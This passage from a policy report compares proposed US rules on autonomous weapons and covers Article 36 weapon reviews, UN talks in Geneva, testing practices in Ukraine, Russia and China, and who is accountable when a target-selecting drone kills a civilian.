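A one-word change in Schiff's bill could have a large effect. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon if it has no mode in which it is *intended* to work autonomously, whereas the bill exempts it only if it lacks the *capability* to do so. Many drones with terminal guidance might be one software update away from choosing their own targets, so lawyers would have to decide whether that counts as a capability. Another clause would forbid uncrewed weapons from selecting new targets after losing communications, which would probably rule out an American equivalent of the drone used in Zaporizhzhia.

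The bill's definition of an autonomous weapon is also worded too broadly. It covers a weapon that can identify, select "or" engage targets without further human intervention, while the directive's definition uses "select and engage". Read literally, the bill's definition would include a system that identifies vehicles and leaves every decision to a person.

The Senate Armed Services Committee preferred the Coons–Reed approach. On 10 June it approved a draft of the annual defence bill with language that, Liang reports, largely follows Coons and Reed's. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it aimed to regulate autonomous weapons rather than hold them back.

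| Duty | 2023 directive | Schiff's bill | Committee text based on Coons–Reed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing | Against an adaptive enemy | The same, with a realistic civilian presence | Against an adaptive enemy, with DOT&E responsible |
| Senior review | Twice, with exemptions and a waiver | Twice, with narrower exemptions | Makes the existing review law |
| Record of failures | DOT&E sets standards for data after fielding | Central record of incidents and unintended behaviour | Central record that includes near misses |
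| Record of targeting | Data sources that personnel can audit | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions | Target data and logic |

Recording near misses could be the most useful of these duties. If a drone locks on to an ambulance and its operator stops it in time, the incident exposes a fault without anyone being killed. With enough such reports, DOT&E could estimate failure rates much sooner than from deaths alone. But it would need staff for this, and the same year's budget request would cut most of its funding.

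Neither set of duties had become law by early December. The Senate referred Schiff's bill to the Armed Services Committee, which then adopted the rival text. The House committee's version of the defence bill would have required the Pentagon to update its own directive and given it more discretion. Negotiators then released a compromise, described in The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). The research and testing title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on DOT&E's deputy directors, regional test hubs and an alternative route for testing. None of its section headings mentions autonomous weapons, so it is uncertain how much of the committee's language survived elsewhere in the bill.

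### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The state must consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the directive requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

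For a rifle, the reviewer can mostly examine what the bullet does, because the soldier chooses the target. An autonomous weapon makes part of that choice itself, so the reviewer also needs evidence about how well it tells lawful targets from unlawful ones. A single accuracy figure isn't enough. If testers show a recognition model 950 military vehicles and 50 civilian ones, and it labels all of them military, it is 95 per cent accurate, but a weapon relying on it would attack every civilian vehicle it met.

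The reviewer therefore needs a separate error rate for protected objects and the number of tests it is based on. Even if the model had made no errors on the 50 civilian vehicles, the true error rate could be as high as 5.8 per cent. The reviewer also needs results for each condition in which commanders expect to use the weapon, because the average can be good even if the weapon fails completely at dusk. If the data are good for open roads and absent for towns, a sensible review would approve the weapon for open roads only.

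All this evidence has to come from the version of the software that will be deployed. A drone that a lawyer approved in January may behave quite differently by June if its model has been retrained, and Article 36 does not specify when a retrained model becomes a new weapon.

States do not have to publish their reviews, or even reveal that they have carried one out, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a review was done, or how carefully.

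### What governments have agreed in Geneva

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019. One makes risk assessment part of the design, development, testing and deployment of these weapons, and another repeats the duty to review new weapons. The principles are not binding and set no standard for how predictable a weapon has to be or how much testing is enough.

The definition that 128 countries accepted in September 2026 establishes which weapons the talks cover, but not how to test them. On 21 November, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

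Even a binding duty to test would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software has passed 30 tests or 3,000. The ICRC proposes a treaty that limits where autonomous weapons may operate and what they may attack. Breaches of those limits would at least leave visible evidence.

### Ukraine, Russia and China

All three countries are parties to Additional Protocol I, so each has the same duty to review new weapons. None is known to publish its reviews, or audits of its testing like those GAO publishes.

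Ukraine is the most open about testing weapons at the front. In July 2025 Reuters reported on a government scheme called Test in Ukraine, in which foreign companies send their weapons, train Ukrainian soldiers online and receive reports on how the weapons performed. This exposes a drone to real jamming within weeks, which is hard to do on an American test range. But the public does not learn how many drones failed or what they hit. The test near Bakhmut suggests that at least one Ukrainian maker tried out a target-selecting weapon with very little means of checking afterwards what it had attacked.

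Outsiders know about Russian testing mainly from wreckage, such as that of the drones in Zaporizhzhia. Russia has not published which tests those drones had to pass before use, or whether a lawyer reviewed them.

There is even less evidence about testing in China. In 2022 it proposed to the UN expert group that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, including ones that nobody can switch off once they have started and ones that evolve by learning from their surroundings. This diplomatic position doesn't show how the Chinese armed forces test the weapons they consider acceptable, or whether that testing is better or worse than American testing.

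### Who answers for an outcome nobody intended

Suppose the drone from the earlier example hits the milk tanker and kills its driver. An engineer wrote the requirement, a company trained the model, an official approved the weapon, a commander gave the order and an operator drew the box, but none of them meant to kill the driver.

Governments that consider existing law sufficient reply that people made all those decisions and can answer for them. A commander must take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, and launching a drone known to confuse milk and fuel would breach that duty. Military law can punish negligence. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and under Additional Protocol I it may have to pay compensation for violations. The White House memorandum takes this approach by keeping commanders and agency heads accountable however capable AI becomes.

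Critics think nobody would be held accountable in too many cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the Pentagon's directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability and other issues. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, which nobody had in the milk tanker case. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent a subordinate's crime, but a drone can't commit a crime. The state owes compensation only if it broke a rule, which it may not have done if everyone took reasonable precautions. If it broke none, the driver's family would have no claim against anybody.

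This problem is older than autonomous weapons. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, without admitting legal liability. Supporters of existing law can point out that a human crew's honest mistake led to the same uncertainty. Critics can answer that autonomy spreads the decisions over more people and more years, which makes it harder to identify who was careless.

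Schiff's bill would deal with this by holding a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, whatever the AI contributed. The family would at least know whom to ask. But that commander would be the highest-ranking officer with command over the weapon, who may have had no way of knowing about a fault in the recognition model. The Army board's recommendation to reprimand an officer over the F/A-18 shootdown shows how easily the last person who might have stopped a strike can be blamed for it.

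Test records could make the allocation of blame fairer, because they show who knew what. An officer who has read that a drone mistook water trucks for fuel trucks when tested in smoke will struggle to call the same mistake in combat an accident. If the army never tested the drone in smoke, the officer has a much better excuse. An army that tests less will therefore find it easier to avoid blame, unless someone has to answer for the missing tests.
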